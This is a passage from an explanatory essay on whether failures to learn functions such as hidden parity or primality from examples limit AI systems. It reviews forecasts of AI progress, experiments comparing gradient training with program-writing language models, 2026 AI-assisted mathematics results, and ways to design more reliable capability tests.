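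The quantisation model suggests a simple way to use learnability in a forecast. If two skills are equally hard but one is ten times rarer in the training data, the rarer one should take about ten times as long to learn. To apply this to a language model, researchers would have to identify the separate skills in ordinary text, measure how often each occurs, and allow for differences in difficulty.

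### What recent forecasts relied on

Public forecasts of AI progress mostly extend trends in aggregate measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models' abilities in AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

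Time horizons have been growing faster, but without any obvious single jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, but saw no very large jumps despite much bigger training runs. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments that began in 2024, describes a similar pattern in an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress roughly doubled in speed for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. The author suspects that both speedups happened because the companies began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

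Some apparent acceleration in time horizons may come from the scale used to measure them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a constant rate, their time horizons would still seem to jump between 2 and 30 minutes. This is another version of Schaeffer's point about scoring rules.

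The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the January 2026 version of the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) objects that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work.

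The clearest recent break in a trend is in pretraining loss. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI's chart shows models by release date, whereas parity experiments and the quantisation model describe loss as training continues. A break in the chart can therefore come from changes in how the company trains its models, even though it looks like the sudden progress after a plateau. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated improvements at once. Neither explanation requires any particular skill to have appeared suddenly.

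Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Two indices of overall capability did not show the break in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this might be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

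Forecasts based on trends have had mixed results. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra extended the time-horizon trend and predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the benchmark's tasks.

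In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

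Other comparisons of forecasts with results are less one-sided. The research group Epoch AI found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, for example, and the result was 40.7%, though the forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) examined AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. They estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

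Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. He did not know whether the faster progress after 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise under steady progress, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake involved a hidden plateau, and a better model of trends and scoring rules would have corrected both.

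None of these forecasts appears to have drawn on learnability theory. Todd reasoned from trends in pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use and software for agents, while Cotra used past time horizons. The theory may not have helped. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but by November 2026 Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Results about what gradient descent cannot learn from labelled examples would, if anything, have made such forecasts more pessimistic.

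## What a failure to learn from examples says about what an AI system can do

A network's failure to learn a function from labelled examples does not show that an AI system can't compute it. A language model can also reason about the examples in writing, or write a program and run it. One of these methods can succeed on a task where another fails.

### Three routes to one hidden parity

Suppose the task is to find a hidden parity over 40 bits from 100 labelled strings. There are 2⁴⁰ possible subsets of the bits, or about a trillion, but the chance that even one wrong subset fits all 100 examples is below 2⁻⁶⁰, so the examples almost certainly determine the answer.

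Gradient training on these examples will almost certainly fail, because the sampling error in the gradient is typically at least 100,000 times larger than the part that depends on the hidden subset. A large network will memorise the 100 strings and do no better than chance on new ones.

A language model can instead read the examples in its prompt and label a new string. If it has to answer at once, it must find the subset without writing anything down, and Bhattamishra's transformers did little better than chance on parities this way. Written reasoning makes elimination modulo 2 possible, but with 40 unknowns this takes around 800 additions of one equation to another, or about 32,000 binary digits if the model writes out every result. A model that got one digit in 10,000 wrong would finish without a mistake only about 4% of the time.

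The same model could recognise that the examples are linear equations and solve them by writing a program. The program is short and runs in a fraction of a second, so the only difficulty is recognising the type of problem.

### Measured results

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared these routes on similar tasks. One task was to compute the parity of 10 unknown bits out of 100. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose those 10 bits, about 16 times as many as the candidate subsets in the 40-bit task. Each task came with 200 labelled examples. To find a program, the researchers showed a language model 100 of the examples, asked it for up to five Python programs, and kept the one that made the fewest errors on the other 100.

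The table gives accuracy on new inputs of 100 bits, or 100 decimal digits for primality. GPT-5 here is GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and "tools" means it could run code.

| Method | Parity of all bits | Parity of 3 hidden bits | Parity of 10 hidden bits | Primality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained from scratch | 49.3% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 labels inputs, no tools | 82% | 47% | 47% | 55% |
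| GPT-5 labels inputs, with tools | 99% | 75% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5 writes a program, no tools | 100% | 50.1% | 50.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a program, with tools | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model from Google, also scored 100% on all four tasks when it wrote programs with tools. Gradient training still failed with more data. A network with 75 million parameters fit 100,000 examples of the 10-bit parity perfectly but got only about half of new strings right, even when the strings had just 30 bits.

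Without tools, GPT-5 probably recognised the rule for the parity of all bits but sometimes miscounted the 1s, since its program was perfect but its own labels contained errors. For the hidden parities, it first had to find the relevant bits. Without tools it could not run elimination to find them, and its programs were no better than guessing. With tools it most likely used elimination or something similarly efficient, because trying all 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets one by one would be far too slow.

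Which functions are hardest also depends on the method used to find them. The parity of all bits is one of the hardest for gradient descent to learn from Gaussian starting weights, but it is an obvious guess for a programmer. Two open-weight models with 32 and 33 billion parameters found it without tools, but neither found any of the hidden parities.

Singhal and colleagues also tested two general systems for automating machine learning, both running GPT-5 with tools. These systems use the language model to build trained predictors, and they scored 49% and 50% on the 10-bit parity task. The same model with tools therefore scored about 50%, 79% or 100% on this task, depending on whether the surrounding software had it produce a trained predictor, labels or a program.

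Program writing has a different limit, because the model must propose the right program. If each proposal is independently correct with probability p, then k proposals all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1/2, five proposals all fail only 3% of the time, but when the model must guess a randomly chosen subset of 40 bits, p is 2⁻⁴⁰. When the labels came from SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed to look random, every method stayed near 50% accuracy, although a short program can compute the function.

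No similar measurement seems to exist for the Möbius function, μ. A program can easily factor numbers up to 10¹³, the range in Lowry-Duda's experiments, so a model that recognised μ from examples could use one to compute it exactly, including the sign that his networks could not learn.

### The argument from the primes

Aidan Rocke and Alexander Kolpakov drew a much broader conclusion from the difficulty of learning primes. They started from a view they attributed to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, that a machine can probably learn any efficiently computable function of interest to humans from a reasonable number of examples. Primality is efficiently computable and interests mathematicians, yet deep learning does badly on it. Rocke and Kolpakov hypothesised that any machine learning model's success rate at predicting the positions of primes tends to zero as the number of primes grows. They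 argued that, if so, machine learning alone cannot lead to human-level intelligence.

A few lines of code can print the list of primes up to any N, but their mathematical case treats that list as if it had no description much shorter than itself. They announced a competition to predict the next thousand primes, with a prize of $100 for each percentage point, and had received no entries by April 2024. They planned to score models on ten rearrangements of the list, which would destroy the order that makes primes predictable. We would learn little about primes from either the lack of entries or a failure on shuffled data.

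A commenter raised a more basic objection, asking how a human who had never heard the definition of a prime would do on this test. Someone replied that image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs using only labels, without definitions. The commenter answered that brains recognise animals automatically, whereas people recognise primes by deliberate calculation, after years of instruction. A fair comparison would give the model instruction too.

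Singhal and colleagues' primality experiment is close to that comparison. GPT-5 had been trained on a great deal of mathematics before it received 100 labelled 100-digit numbers. Its published reasoning starts with rules about the last digit and the digit sum, then moves to remainders, and ends with the Miller–Rabin test, a fast primality test with a negligible chance of error. This is strong evidence against Rocke and Kolpakov's conclusion, because machine learning produced the system that recovered the rule. The result doesn't show that GPT-5 could have invented such a test if nobody had published one.

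### Mathematical results in 2026

AI's recent results in mathematics are better evidence about whether AI can invent. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reports that Claude gave up on that goal but raised the share of these zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The mathematician James Maynard called this a genuinely interesting contribution, but saw no way for any of these approaches to prove the hypothesis.

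Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude about three months later. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

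These results are compatible with small networks guessing the sign of μ, because proving a theorem about μ is a different task from predicting its values. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large the sum of μ can become, but it does not give μ(n) for any particular n.

Claude's work in August resembles the search for programs more than training on labels. It tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other instances of Claude vet its approaches. For the November proof, Lean checked the finished argument exactly. With a reliable check, most proposals can be wrong without harming the result. A network trained on the labels of a hidden parity has no comparable way to discard a wrong subset.

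### Workable rather than optimal algorithms

Vaintrob neither dismisses the parity results nor treats them as a limit on AI. His summary is that neural networks are not weak, but also not optimal.

His standard of optimality is Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives every possible function a prior probability and updates them as examples arrive. With equal priors on all 2⁴⁰ subsets, it would assign the right one a probability close to 1 after 100 examples. Some researchers have suggested that stochastic gradient descent behaves roughly like such a learner on real problems. Hidden parity is a clear counterexample, because gradient descent fails to find the right subset even when there are enough examples to identify it with near certainty.

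Vaintrob suggests that language models acquire complex skills because their training data also contains simpler tasks, which help them learn the harder ones. This could lead them to general methods that work but are not the most efficient. He calls this a soft conclusion. Real training may never require anything like a large parity, and even an optimal learner might need the simpler tasks for other reasons.

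How much this failure limits an AI system therefore depends largely on how often real tasks contain parity-like parts. One commenter considered parity pathological but would not be surprised if training data included similar problems. Vaintrob was also undecided, replying that most of what we know about human thinking is highly parallel, but that the brain could also run long sequences of steps that give no partial results.

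Attention heads that are useful only in combination, which Baherwani and colleagues found in small language models, are the most direct evidence for such parts. Comparing scores with and without written reasoning is less conclusive. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives these results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Without written reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
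| Parity | 49.6% | 76.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.3% | 76.8% |
| Questions on long texts (QuALITY) | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 76.8% | 79.2% |

The model hardly needs written steps for everyday reasoning or reading, so those tasks can't depend much on a computation that fails without written steps. The model does need them for mathematics, but this is weak evidence that mathematics has parts that, like parity, are hard to learn from examples. A long calculation could also require written steps even if the model could easily learn each step separately.

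Singhal and colleagues' tests, by contrast, suggest that rules like hidden parities are uncommon in ordinary data. They used five standard datasets, on subjects such as income, diabetes and chess endgames, with 100 training examples and 100 for validation. Searching for programs gave the best accuracy on only one of the five, and was within two percentage points of the best method on the others. If such rules were common, program search should have had a large advantage. This evidence is also limited, because the search could have missed complicated rules and the datasets are far simpler than the text that language models learn from.

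Some language-model abilities probably have parity-like parts, but there is little sign that these parts dominate ordinary tasks. Vaintrob's conclusion that training finds workable rather than optimal algorithms is plausible, but the parity results alone cannot establish it for language models.

### Failures on easy tasks

Current models still make mistakes that look absurd given how well they do mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

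The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, the chance of answering every question in a family correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of failure, only about 61% of families would pass. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions, some of which a model gets wrong every time.

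Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the questions are not a random sample of easy tasks. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final families, though nobody tested them on repeated attempts or on the variants.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 questions about visual tasks that are easy for people.

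Most of these errors do not look like failures to learn a parity. A network that has not learned a hidden parity does no better than chance on any string, so a model with a similar gap should fail all four variants of a question. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the question families with any failure had only one problematic question, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. Also, 173 of the 303 counting errors were near misses, typically off by one. One would expect near misses from a function that gives partial credit, where a rough count is already useful.

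Sensitivity may explain some of the counting errors, because adding or removing one object always changes the exact count, just as flipping one bit always changes the parity. If it does, errors should increase with the number of objects when everything else stays the same. The theory doesn't specifically cover partly hidden objects, which were involved in 16% of the failures.

When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. This is roughly what one would expect, because written intermediate steps can divide up a long computation but can't recover a detail that the model never extracted from the image.

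In another 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. These errors are closer to those of the networks that predicted μ² from divisibility by 2. A model using a rule that is usually right gets most of the available score, and its failures show up only on inputs chosen to expose them.

### Designing better tests

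A test of what an AI system can do should let it reason in writing and use tools, but researchers have to exclude both when they test what the network computes internally. Asking a model to answer immediately is not enough to exclude written reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B scored 54.1% on school mathematics when asked for an immediate answer, 33.8% when forced to give one, and 94.9% with written reasoning. The measured benefit of reasoning was therefore about 41 or 61 percentage points, depending on whether the model was asked or forced to answer immediately.

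Removing the reasoning from a model trained to use it can also be misleading. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained to write intermediate steps computed parity perfectly on strings of 8 to 256 bits, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps. Other transformers, which wrote no steps but were trained with feedback on more than the final answer, solved parity in 15 of 18 runs. The first group's drop to chance reflected how those models had learned to answer, and did not prove that the task requires written steps.

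Changing the length and encoding of the inputs helps distinguish a learned rule from a narrower pattern. Singhal and colleagues trained networks on 10-bit strings and tested on up to 100 bits. The networks' accuracy fell towards chance, while the programs for a parity of three hidden bits kept working. The researchers also added 47 to each number in the primality task before labelling it. The correct program needs only one extra addition, but GPT-5's accuracy with tools fell from 100% to 80.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 68.1%. Both models evidently relied in part on recognising a familiar function.

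Scores should be compared with the best simple shortcut as well as with a constant guess. In the original primality task, half of the numbers were prime, and all the composite ones ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9. About a third of such composites are multiples of 3, so calling multiples of 3 composite and everything else prime is right about 67% of the time. None of the methods that predicted labels directly did better than 62%, so even their apparent success on primes was worse than checking for divisibility by 3.

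Finally, a test should report how often a system succeeds on every repeated attempt, alongside its average and best scores. In Kelly and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 on consistency. The gap between ways of solving a hidden parity task is even wider. A model that labels each string correctly with probability 79%, independently of the others, gets 16 in a row right about 2% of the time, while a program that computes the parity of the correct subset gets all of them right.
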